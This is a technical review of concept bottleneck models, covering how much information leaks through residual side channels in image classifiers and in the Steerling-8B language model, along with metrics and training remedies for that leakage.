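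Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra information in bird models. One was a Concept Embedding Model, which gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts from the vectors. Trained on the labels of individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of species. A linear classifier that saw only its concept scores reached 52.2%. With the scores rounded to yes or no, a linear classifier reached 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that can be reached from the true labels. About 15 points of accuracy therefore came from information outside the scores, and another 13 came from the scores' exact values, which rounding removes.

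Rounding was much less effective on an ordinary concept bottleneck model, whose scores supported 57.2% before rounding and 52.1% after. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can easily encode a species, particularly if the model infers the answers from the species. Rounding therefore doesn't guarantee that the leakage is gone.

Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a small patch of the photograph to see where the information came from. Species accuracy from the concept scores was 72% when the network used the whole image, and fell to 43%, 32% and 16% with patches 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide. Smaller patches also made the concepts harder to detect, which explains some of the drop. But going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy only from 96% to 90%, while species accuracy fell 29 points.

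Even the patch-based model often responded most strongly to the wrong part of the photograph. When it was trained on labels that are identical for every photograph of a species, its strongest response was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species best, so the model used it to predict the colours of other body parts. Training on the labels of individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

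A simpler test, which works on any model, is to blur the part of the image that a concept describes and check whether the concept's score falls. In the Concept Embedding Model, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when the blur was in a random place. Blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using that part, but its concept scores barely showed this.

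### The price of a long concept bank

Long banks make all of these problems harder to spot. Knab and colleagues note that a useful concept set has to be sufficient for the task and also small enough to inspect. Shang and colleagues tried to capture this in their Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE):

*CUE = 10,000 × accuracy ÷ (number of concepts × average letters per concept)*

On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scores 2.54 with 387 concepts, while LaBo scores 0.12 with 2,000 long descriptions. But on CIFAR-10, the basic post-hoc model scores highest (5.11), slightly ahead of Res-CBM (5.09), although its accuracy is almost 8 points lower. Using fewer and shorter concepts raises the score so much that a model with one three-letter concept would score 333 by guessing at random among the ten classes.

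Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise CUE for having no clear upper limit and for depending on how people write the concepts. Their broader complaint is that most studies report only accuracy, which hides large and redundant banks. They propose Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA):

*CEA = accuracy ÷ (log_k m)^0.25, where k = log₂(number of classes), rounded up*

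Here m is the number of concepts, and k is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish the classes, which is the lower end of the range that Shang and colleagues suggest. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, with the most accurate model first. DN-CBM uses named patterns from a sparse autoencoder as its concepts, and PS-CBM is the model from Zhao and colleagues, which merges concepts that respond to the same images.

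| Model | Number of concepts | Accuracy | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 545 | 78.3% | 59.0 |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 77.3% | 53.4 |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.2% | 57.0 |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.8% | 51.6 |
| Res-CBM | 291 | 71.8% | 56.7 |

DN-CBM ranks second by accuracy and Res-CBM ranks last, but Res-CBM ranks above DN-CBM by CEA. One of DN-CBM's explanations for a bird shows the problem with a large concept bank. Its top five concepts include "Worcestershire" and "Alexa", and the remaining concepts contribute more than twice as much as those five combined.

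CEA is still lenient. With ten classes, going from 256 concepts to 4,096 reduces it by only about 10%. Like CUE, it can't detect false names, because random strings get the same score as real words if the accuracy and the number of concepts are the same.

### Controls for a discovery experiment

If 30 rounds of discovery reduce the need for a residual from 10 points to 3, but adding 30 random words would have reduced it to 6, the choice of words accounts for only 3 points of the 7-point reduction. Random words are a weak control, though, because discovery searches thousands of candidates for the most useful directions and could find some among irrelevant words too. A fairer control would repeat the whole procedure with a candidate bank of the same size containing only Roman law terms. If that also reduced the need to about 3 points, the accuracy would not be evidence that the names are right.

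The next check is to replace every learned vector with the exact vector for its word, then refit the classifier. If the need for the residual rises from 3 points back to 8, most of what discovery recovered came from information in the learned vectors that the words don't capture.

Word vectors can also respond to the wrong evidence, so the names should be tested separately. People, or a separate vision model, could score a sample of images for each concept from its name alone, without knowing the class. If they knew the class, a name like "bird pizza" could pass the test. A classifier refitted on these scores would show how much of the accuracy the named concepts can account for. Limiting each class to about five concepts would keep small information leaks from adding up.

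The strongest test would use a dataset with reliable concept labels and delete some concepts from the bank before discovery starts. The experimenter then knows what is missing and has the true labels needed to compute CTL. If the deleted concept is "striped", a method that works should recover the lost accuracy with a concept named "striped" or something similar, and the new concept's score should fall when someone blurs the stripes.

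## Does a model stop using the residual once its concepts suffice?

Adding concepts usually makes a residual less necessary. But training for accuracy alone does not penalize a model for using a residual that duplicates its concepts, and in several experiments models relied heavily on a residual they hardly needed. Changes to training can reduce this overuse, although some lower accuracy or make further concepts harder to discover.

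### Need falls as the bank grows

The best evidence on whether a model still needs the residual comes from Marcou and colleagues. Their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-SCBM) has a residual of 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables beside its concepts. With more concepts, its lead over a similar model with no residual shrank from 23.3 points to 0.9 on the animal dataset (9 versus 85 concepts) and from 19.2 points to 0.5 on the bird dataset (22 versus 112 concepts).

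Res-SCBM also trains with a loss that the other model lacks, so part of its lead may not come from the residual. Without that loss, the gain still falls sharply as the concept bank grows, from 23.4 to 0.7 points on the animals and from 15.4 to −0.4 points on the birds. With the full bird bank, the residual makes no clear difference.

The small banks are random selections from the full ones, not early stages of discovery. The nine animal concepts, for example, include "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary". A discovery method would pick useful concepts first, so the need for the residual would probably fall faster at the start. Two bank sizes per dataset are also too few to show the shape of the curve between them.

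On the bird data, the residual seems to make up for wrongly predicted concepts as well as missing ones. A linear classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts reached 84.9%, compared with 49.0% for the model without a residual and 68.2% for Res-SCBM. The 22 concepts therefore contain most of the information that separates the species, but the models can't predict them reliably from photographs. A larger bank probably helps in part because related concepts, such as the colours of the breast and the underparts, can compensate for each other's errors. A newly discovered concept could reduce the need for the residual in the same way, even if the bank already covered what it describes.

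*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) provides similar evidence from forecasting. It predicts fine-particle air pollution in Beijing from the weather and other pollutants. A language model proposes concepts, such as calm air, and writes a short program to label each one in the data. With the residual switched off, the forecasting error fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues added concepts for short stretches of the forecast period. They didn't train a model with a residual for each number of concepts, so the result shows that forecasts from concepts improved, but not how much a residual would still have helped.

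### Why accuracy leaves reliance undetermined

Take a simpler version of the knee example, y = 3a + 2b, where bone spurs (a) and narrow joint space (b) are again +1 or −1 and all combinations are equally common. The bank contains only a. The residual consists of two numbers, r₁ and r₂, which happen to equal a and b. The model can then predict

*w·a + (3 − w)·r₁ + 2·r₂*

Because r₁ equals a, this is exactly right for every value of w.

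The value of w matters only when someone switches the residual off. Setting both residual numbers to their mean of zero leaves w·a, and the average squared error becomes

*(3 − w)² + 4*

The 4 measures the need for the residual, since no weight on a can replace the missing b. The (3 − w)² term measures overuse of the residual. It is 0 when w is 3, and 9 when w is 0 and the model ignores the concept. The weight can also be negative. With w = −3, the model is still perfectly accurate, but correcting "bone spurs" from absent to present lowers the predicted severity by 6 points.

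The value a model learns depends on how it is trained. A small penalty on squared weights favours equal weights of 1.5 on a and r₁, and so does gradient descent from zero weights. If the residual contains n copies of a, the same rule gives the concept a weight of 3 ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.14 for 20 copies and 0.006 for 500. A real residual wouldn't consist entirely of copies, but the calculation shows how a large one can take most of the weight from a concept that would have been enough.

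The same problem can leave a newly discovered concept unused. Suppose a discovery round adds b to the bank with a starting weight of zero and leaves the residual as it was. The model already predicts y perfectly through r₂, so there is no error for further training to correct, and the weight on b stays at zero. Need has fallen from 4 to 0 and reliance hasn't changed. (Res-CBM avoids this, because it trains its concept classifier on predictions that leave the residual out.)

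### Trained models that overuse their residuals

Zabounidis and colleagues tested for overuse of the residual on bird species, with majority-vote labels, and on the severity of knee arthritis, two tasks where the true concepts almost determine the answer. They also tested CIFAR-100 with deliberately incomplete concepts. The concepts were 20 broad categories of five classes each, so a model using only the category can reach at most 20% accuracy.

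The table compares models with no residual, with a plain residual, and with a "disentangled" residual trained to be independent of the concepts. The last three columns show accuracy after the researchers replaced the concepts with their true values, replaced the concepts with those of another image, or replaced the residual with random values.

| Task | Residual | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
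|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | none | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds | plain | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | disentangled | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knees | none | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knees | plain | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knees | disentangled | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | plain | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | disentangled | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

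On the knee data, adding a plain residual raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the model hardly needed it. But the model with the residual made little use of its concepts. Replacing them with another patient's concepts lowered its accuracy by just 5 points, and replacing them with the true concepts raised it only to 78%, compared with 96% for the model without a residual.

It is surprising that the final classifier came to depend on the residual, because Zabounidis and colleagues trained it on the true concept values. The classifier may have done so because the residual could fit the training images just as well as the concepts could. If a network can memorise the answer for each training image, its residual carries that answer however good the concepts are.

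Debot and Marra found overuse of the residual in other designs too. They trained five kinds of model with side channels on two tasks. In CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the models predicted the labels "male", "young" and "attractive" from other facial attributes, which are not sufficient to determine those labels. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts recorded which digits were in the images, which is sufficient to compute the sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low Sidechannel Independence Scores (the share of answers that stay the same without the residual), even when they added the digits with a neural network that could have computed the sum from the concepts.

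The comparison with models trained under a penalty on the side channel may overstate overuse of the side channel. The penalised models had a learned replacement for it, while the others had its average, so some of the difference could come from the type of replacement.

Models with a linear final layer had to use the side channel on MNIST-Addition. Such a layer gives each first digit i a score uᵢ and each second digit j a score vⱼ, and predicts that the sum is 3 if uᵢ + vⱼ exceeds a threshold t. To classify 0 + 3 and 3 + 0 correctly, it needs u₀ + v₃ and u₃ + v₀ to each exceed t, so the four scores must total more than 2t. But to classify 0 + 0 and 3 + 3 correctly, it needs u₀ + v₀ and u₃ + v₃ to each be at most t, so the same four scores must total at most 2t. No choice of scores satisfies both conditions.

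Under the penalty, these models were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but inaccurate. A model that learns logical rules could in principle have avoided this tradeoff, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it reached near-perfect accuracy while barely using its side channel. The concept bank was the same, so the model had lacked a way to combine the concepts.

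### Larger residuals and larger banks

Res-SCBM has a mechanism for keeping its residual consistent with corrected concepts. For each image, the network estimates how strongly every concept score varies together with every residual score. Correcting a concept then shifts the residual as well. With one concept and one residual score, the shift is

*residual shift = (covariance ÷ variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score)*

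If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1, and a correction moves the concept score from −1 to +3, the residual score rises by 2.

This mechanism wasn't enough in the earlier stress test, where the bird model with 500 residual variables barely responded to corrections unless it was trained with the additional loss. The standard Res-SCBM, with 20 variables and the loss, exceeded 90% accuracy once every concept was correct. Marcou and colleagues point out that concept accuracy improved about equally in all versions, so the difference must come from how the models used the corrected concepts. The pattern fits the calculation with n copies, although this concept bank was incomplete, so some reliance on the residual was necessary.

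Several models had stopped responding to corrections when they had only 22 bird concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that the same designs did respond when trained with the complete set of 112, though less than a model with almost no leakage. Adding concepts can therefore restore some of the concepts' influence even if the training method stays the same.

This result best supports the idea that a model relies less on its residual when it needs it less. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model can respond well to corrections and still depend on its residual, as the plain bird model in the table does.

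### How the remedies differ

The knee example shows how several remedies work. Let w be the weight on the concept a, u the weight on its copy r₁, and v the weight on r₂, which carries the missing concept b.

Kalampalikis and colleagues use dropout, which switches the whole side channel off in a random fraction p of training steps. The average error is then

*(1 − p)·[(3 − w − u)² + (2 − v)²] + p·[(3 − w)² + 4]*

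The second bracket is smallest when w = 3. The first bracket is then zero if u = 0 and v = 2. So even a small p removes the overuse in this example, and the model keeps everything it needs from the residual.

Debot and Marra instead add a penalty for disagreement between the normal prediction and the one without the side channel, with a strength β:

*(3 − w − u)² + (2 − v)² + β·(u² + v²)*

This also gives w = 3 and u = 0, but v shrinks to 2 ÷ (1 + β). With β = 1, the model recovers only half of the missing concept's effect through the residual, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1.

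| Training method | Weight on concept a | Weight on its copy | Weight on missing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | any w | 3 − w | 2 |
| Concepts first, then residual | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Dropout of the residual | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Disentangling | 3 | no copy exists | 2 |
| Agreement penalty, β = 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Debot and Marra's experiments are consistent with this for dropout. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, dropout raised the Sidechannel Independence Score only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Their own penalty raised the score further but lowered accuracy by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength. In the linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points, while the penalty shifted much of the weight from unnamed neurons to concepts.

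Debot and Marra adapted Res-CBM's idea of fitting the concepts first, but it raised the Sidechannel Independence Score only slightly on CelebA. This may be because a residual fitted afterwards isn't trained to preserve the answers the concepts give. It can raise accuracy slightly while making many wrong answers right and many right answers wrong, and every change lowers the score. Only the agreement penalty discourages all of these changes.

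Concepts-first fitting can also inflate the weight on a concept that is correlated with one missing from the bank. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5 in the knee data, the best weight on a alone is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, because spurs now serve partly as evidence of a narrow joint space. Correcting "bone spurs" would then change the prediction by 8 instead of 6. The weight returns to 3 if b is added to the bank and the whole concept classifier is refitted.

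### What a penalty on the residual can hide

Jiang and colleagues penalise the squared size of the values in their residual. They trained the pollution model once at each of three penalty strengths, using the same concepts each time. Errors in the table are in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Penalty strength | Error in normal mode | Error with concepts only | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 | 161% |
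| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 15.35 | 15.43 | 0.5% |

The strongest penalty made the residual almost irrelevant and raised the normal error by 21%. It also more than halved the error of forecasts that use only concepts, to 15.43. The concepts were evidently enough to reach that error all along, and it is only 2.7 above the error of the best model in the table. Under the weakest penalty, removing the residual raised the error by 20.4, so most of that increase came from the model relying on the residual more than it needed to.

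The drop from 161% to 0.5% occurred with the same concept bank, but it could be mistaken for the effect of a much better one. A study of discovery therefore has to keep the penalty fixed between rounds.

A penalty on the size of the residual has the same weakness as the weight share, because a network can shrink the residual values and enlarge the weights applied to them without changing its predictions. The strong penalty evidently worked in this experiment, but an agreement penalty is safer because it depends only on the predictions.

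Any penalty on the residual may also push its contents into the concept scores. When Jiang and colleagues took a model without a residual and replaced its concept scores with the true yes-or-no labels, the error rose from 15.4 to 23.3. They explain that the scores had come to express degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold". The forecasts therefore rely on more information than the labels convey, although this seems harmless.

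Debot and Marra limit this problem by rounding the concept scores and not training the concept predictor on errors in the final answer. Res-CBM has no such protection for its discovered vectors, so an agreement penalty could move unnamed information from the residual into them.

A bypass can form even in a part of the model that isn't labeled as a residual. Jiang and colleagues studied ProtoTS, an earlier forecaster that compares each input with 12 typical patterns and combines their curves according to the similarity scores. A separate network rescales each curve. In tests, the average similarity scores all stayed close to one-twelfth, while the rescaling carried most of the information about the input. Forcing the scores to vary more lowered accuracy noticeably. Switching off only the labeled residual would not reveal this kind of bypass.

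### Keeping the residual independent of the concepts

Disentangling tries to stop the residual from containing the concepts in the first place. The most effective version that Zabounidis and colleagues tested reduces the mutual information between the two. An extra network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and training lowers the quantity

*average log q(r | c) for matching pairs − average log q(r | c) for shuffled pairs*

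If the concepts reveal nothing about the residual, q does equally well on both kinds of pair, and the difference is zero.

Two simpler versions remove only correlations between the residual and the concepts, so they can miss other kinds of dependence. Suppose one number in the residual is +2 or −2 when a bird has a crest and +1 or −1 when it doesn't, with both signs equally likely. Its correlation with "crest" is zero, but its size still shows whether the bird has one. On the bird images, models trained with the simpler methods were still about 60% accurate when given another image's concepts, compared with 19% for the mutual-information method.

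The method came closest to eliminating overuse of the residual on the knee dataset, where random residual values lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. On the bird dataset, they lowered it from 76% to 44%, even though a model without a residual reached 75%. On CIFAR-100, where the residual is essential, disentangling did not lower accuracy, and it raised accuracy with true concepts from 72% to 83%. The residual's remaining role there seems to be choosing among the five classes in each category.

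Elsewhere, disentangling lowered accuracy by 3 points on the birds and 5 on the knees, where the disentangled model did slightly worse than the one without a residual. In the later paper, which covers five datasets, Zabounidis and colleagues report that the mutual-information method restores reliance on concepts without lowering accuracy. In the earlier experiments, the method also lowered accuracy by 3 points on a version of the bird task with the original, noisy concept labels. The researchers suggest that disentangling only does harm with such labels, because it makes the model use concepts that are often wrong. Newly discovered concepts may well be unreliable in the same way.

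As Debot and Marra argue, making the residual independent of the concepts is also a different goal from reducing reliance on it. An independent residual can still determine many answers using information unrelated to the concepts. In other models, some dependence is useful. Debot and Marra's rule-based model uses its side channel to select which rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a side channel independent of them could only select a rule at random. Res-SCBM also needs some dependence, because otherwise correcting a concept could not update the residual.

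### Training on corrected concepts

The additional loss in Res-SCBM comes from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. It penalises wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value:

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the answer when all concepts are correct)*

In the knee example, this discourages using r₁ only if r₁ is less accurate than the true label. Suppose r₁ disagrees with the true value of a on 10% of the training images. Each disagreement is a difference of 2, so a weight of u on r₁ adds 0.4u² to the average squared error, and the best u is zero. If r₁ matches a on every training image, the loss is the same whichever channel the model uses.

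*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* tested the loss on a bird model with 22 concepts and a residual of 500 numbers. For each species, it compared the model's five largest weights with those of a concept model that has almost no leakage. On average, 4.31 of the five matched when the model was trained with the loss, and 2.01 matched when it was trained without it. Two low-leakage models with different random starting points shared 4.45. The paper concludes that a model with a large residual can use its concepts in much the same way as one without.

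The comparison is good evidence that the loss gives concepts prominent weights, but it leaves out the smaller weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, 500 weights of 0.1 contribute as much variance to a class score as five weights of 1. The model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the low-leakage model, so it must have used a lot of information beyond the concepts. The paper presents this as desirable when the bank is incomplete, because the alternative is a much less accurate model that also explains only what its concepts cover.

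Experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the loss might not prevent overuse of the residual when the concept bank is complete. Their final classifier saw only true concepts in training, which is close to using this loss alone, and their plain residuals still dominated. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that combining the loss with dropout was useful on a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class. The dropout switched off 75% of the residual neurons during training to keep them from memorising the images.

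The loss added only about 10% to the training time of one model. It also requires a true label for every concept, which is harder to meet because discovered concepts rarely have one. A vision-language model could supply the labels, but the loss would then train the bottleneck model to rely on the vision-language model's mistakes.

### Choosing a remedy for a discovery loop

A discovery method needs a residual that clearly shows what the concept bank lacks. A strong agreement penalty makes this harder because it weakens the missing concept along with the duplicates. Dropout and concepts-first fitting suit discovery better because they leave the missing information at full strength, at least in the knee example.

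Concepts-first fitting and disentangling can still distort what the search finds. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5, fitting a first leaves 2b − a for the residual to explain, which is uncorrelated with a and has a correlation of 0.87 with b. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, the remainder's correlation with b is only 0.44, and a search for the closest word could easily choose something else. A disentangled residual has the same problem because it must also exclude whatever b shares with a. Training each candidate together with the existing concepts, as Res-CBM does, reduces the problem.

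After each round, the experimenter should refit the concept classifier without the residual, then train a new residual from scratch. Otherwise the old residual may keep supplying information that the new concept could provide. The dropout rate and the size of the residual should stay the same throughout. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues, the plain model given true concepts was most accurate with a residual of about two numbers and became less accurate as the residual grew, so shrinking the residual can change how a model uses its concepts even if the concept bank stays the same.

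The agreement penalty is more useful once the search is over. An experimenter could train models with the original and enlarged banks, using a range of penalties for each, and compare their accuracy at the same Sidechannel Independence Score. If the new concepts supply information that the model previously got from the residual, the enlarged bank should give higher accuracy at any score that the original bank could reach only by losing accuracy.

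## How large is the residual in a language model with more than 100,000 concepts?

Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has almost 135,000 concepts, compared with a few hundred in most of the image models described so far. By Guide Labs' measure, the residual supplies about 12% of the input to its predictions. But the model learned about 100,000 of its concepts without labels, and the published figures don't show how much the predictions depend on them. The share of the input that has no human-readable name could therefore be much larger than 12%.

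### Known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in the position it is most confident about, then the next, until the block is full. For each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the context. Most language models turn h directly into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

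*h = known part + discovered part + residual*

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each of 33,732 labelled concepts. Each weight is the model's estimate of how likely that concept is to be present. The labels come from an automated pipeline that tagged passages of the training text with topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and stylistic features, such as sarcasm. The discovered part is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual is h minus these two parts.

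The output layer is linear, so each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. This doesn't guarantee that the concepts influence the answer because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes, the three parts always add up to the original h. If someone scrambled the concept scores and let the model recompute the residual, the residual would offset the change and the output would stay the same.

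Guide Labs trains the model to use its concepts by applying dropout to the residual. The dropout rate is 10% during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% during "mid-training", a further 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code.

### The reconstruction and independence losses

Two further losses determine what the discovered concepts learn. The reconstruction loss trains them to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out:

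*target = h − known part according to the labels*

*reconstruction loss = average squared distance between the discovered part and the target*

Suppose a passage labeled "law" has a hidden state of two numbers, h = (5, 3), and the vector for "law" is (4, 0). The target for the discovered part is then (5, 3) − (4, 0) = (1, 3). Suppose the model produces (1, 2) instead and gives "law" a score of 0.5, which makes the known part (2, 0). The residual is (5, 3) − (2, 0) − (1, 2) = (2, 1). The 2 comes from underestimating "law" and the 1 from imperfect reconstruction.

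The independence loss discourages the discovered part from duplicating the known part. It is the sum of the squared covariances between every number in the known part and every number in the discovered part. Without this loss, the discovered concepts might contain a second copy of "law", and switching off the labelled concept would leave the copy active. Like the simpler disentangling methods described earlier, the loss detects only linear relationships.

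During mid-training, Guide Labs added a similar penalty on covariance between the residual and the known part. Neither penalty separates the residual from the discovered part, so the two can still carry the same information.

### The residual shrank without new concepts

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of each prediction with a version of the logit share, which has the weaknesses described earlier:

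*concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)*

On held-out text, the average concept share rose from 62% to 85% during pretraining and continued to rise afterwards.

| Stage | Concept share | Residual share | Independence loss | Match between names and tokens (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.55 | 3.77 |
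| Instruction tuning | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.86 | 3.81 |

The model had the same number of concepts throughout, so the residual's share can fall a long way without new concepts. Part of the fall in mid-training may come from tripling the dropout rate. Instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests, reduced the residual further but nearly doubled the independence loss, meaning that the known and discovered parts overlapped more.

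The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the concept share as "over 84%". It describes weights trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the mid-trained model, whose concept share is given as 87.6%. Neither source explains why the two figures differ. The measurements may have used different held-out text or different formulas. For example, if the known part contributes +3 to a logit, the discovered part −1 and the residual +0.5, the formula above gives a concept share of 4 ÷ 4.5, or 89%. Adding the two concept parts before taking the absolute value would give 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%.

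### How much of the concept share has a name?

Guide Labs has described the discovered part both as concepts and as residual, and the choice is partly a matter of definition. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe an earlier design with only two parts and call the second the residual. The documentation for Guide Labs' software package, *Steerling*, still calls the discovered part "residual features" and describes the actual residual as a small correction.

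If only named concepts count as concepts, every discovered concept belongs to the residual until someone names it, and the published concept share isn't enough to calculate the size of this wider residual. For example, the known concepts might supply 50% and the discovered ones 37.6%, leaving 12.4% for the original residual. If half of the discovered contribution comes from named concepts, the other half adds 18.8%, and the wider residual is about 31%.

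The discovered part may well be large, because the labels describe passages that are typically at least 150 tokens long. Knowing that a passage is about tenancy law isn't enough to choose between "the" and "a" as the next word, so the model needs information about grammar and spelling from somewhere else. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports discovered concepts that fit this explanation, including one for British spellings, one for "you" in six languages and one for numbers written as words.

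To name a discovered concept, Guide Labs multiplies the concept's vector by the output layer and looks at the tokens it promotes most. If those tokens share a theme, the theme becomes the name. Guide Labs shows 50 examples in its post and says thousands are easy to find, but doesn't report how many of the 101,196 concepts have a convincing name.

A language model that saw each concept's top tokens and label rated most known and discovered concepts 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness. A coherence score computed from the bottleneck model's own numbers was lower for discovered concepts, typically 0.20 to 0.30, than for known ones, at 0.35 to 0.45. These results suggest that many discovered concepts are meaningful. But the top tokens show only what a concept makes more likely, and a complete name would also have to describe when the concept is active. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favour"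 might respond to any British text or only to one kind.

Guide Labs tested the names of the known concepts with human annotators. In the first round, annotators saw the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts' passages, without the concept's name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the pipeline's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. These results support the names as descriptions of the training text, but they don't show whether the model's vectors mean the same thing. The evidence for that is in the last column of the table, where a language model rated how well each vector's top tokens fit its name.

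### More concepts, but no new directions

A full table of 101,196 discovered vectors with 4,096 numbers each would take about 414 million parameters. To save memory and computation, Guide Labs builds every discovered vector from the same 256 base vectors. This low-rank form is about 15 times smaller, but it confines the whole discovered part to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

That limits how well the discovered part can match its target. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the average squared size of the target along its principal directions, from largest to smallest. Then

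*smallest possible reconstruction loss = λ₂₅₇ + λ₂₅₈ + … + λ₄₀₉₆*

If the target varied equally in every direction, 256 dimensions could capture only 6% of its variance. Hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, so the real limit is probably far higher.

For a given known part, this is a lower bound on the reconstruction loss. It isn't a strict lower bound on the residual, because training could adjust the 33,732 known vectors to cover the other dimensions. But the known concepts also have to match their labels, so training can't adjust them freely to cover all of those dimensions.

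In an experiment on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, replacing the full table of discovered vectors with the low-rank form reduced the concept share from about 90% to about 80%, so the residual's share doubled to about 20%. Benchmark performance was about the same either way. The 8-billion-parameter model later reached a smaller residual share with the same 256 base vectors, so 20% is not a general limit.

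One experiment in the same set comes closest to testing the effect of adding concepts. Guide Labs increased the number of discovered concepts from 101,196 to 168,660, or from three to five times the number of known concepts, and the concept share did not measurably change.

Both versions used 256 base vectors, so the extra 67,464 concepts could not add any new directions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 101,196 discovered concepts were already enough. The full table halved the residual's share with no more concepts than the low-rank one. As in the image models, the number of independent directions seems to matter more than the number of concepts.

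The low-rank form also makes individual discovered concepts harder to interpret. There are about 395 discovered concepts for every available dimension, so combinations very different from the one given by the model's scores can produce the same discovered part, and therefore the same output.

### Removing the residual

The release post reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence about reliance than the concept share, and setting the residual to zero is a fair test for a model trained with dropout. However, in many such benchmarks the model chooses between a few given answers, and this may be easier without a residual than writing text from a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. The test also keeps the discovered concepts. Running the model on its known concepts alone would show how much it depends on all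 its unlabeled parts.

The result was different in the HellaSwag experiment described earlier, where a model with about 1.5 billion parameters was trained without a residual. It scored 0.31 instead of 0.36, losing almost half of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.25. Its error in predicting text was also higher throughout training.

These two results are compatible because the finished model had a residual during training, even if it can now mostly do without one. The smaller model trained without a residual, so it had to learn through concept scores that are unreliable early in training. Guide Labs' setup also appears to prevent the prediction loss from training the rest of the network through the discovered concepts, so removing the residual may have removed the main way for the network to learn.

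The low-rank form could also explain part of the loss. The model without a residual had to fit its discovered part into 256 of its 2,304 dimensions. Guide Labs separately tested using a full table of discovered vectors and removing the residual, but reports no model with both changes. Ismail and colleagues describe a design with no residual and no low-rank form, and report that it almost matched ordinary models on benchmarks at three sizes. The large penalty in the later experiment is therefore weak evidence that a language model needs unnamed information outside its concepts.

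### Does the residual vanish with more compute?

Guide Labs also trained a series of smaller models and fitted a curve to their concept shares:

*m(C) = e − A·C^(−β)*

Here m is the concept share, C is the amount of computation used in training, and e is the ceiling that m approaches as C grows without limit. A sets the size of the gap below the ceiling, and β sets how quickly the gap closes.

For diffusion models, the type that includes Steerling-8B, the fitted ceiling is 1.000 and β is 0.134, so ten times as much compute multiplies the residual's share by 10^(−0.134), or 0.73. Halving the share takes about 180 times as much compute.

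For autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right, the ceiling is 0.937 and β is 0.212. At Steerling-8B's level of compute, both curves predict a concept share of 91.5%. The next table extends them further.

| Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Residual share, diffusion curve | Residual share, autoregressive curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
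| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 6.4% |

One curve goes to zero and the other levels off above 6%, but they are hard to tell apart at any scale Guide Labs has tested. The 90% intervals for the ceilings run from about 0.85 to 1 for the diffusion models and 0.89 to 1 for the autoregressive ones. A ceiling of 1.000 is the highest value the fit allows. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that the small models don't show enough of a bend to locate the ceiling.

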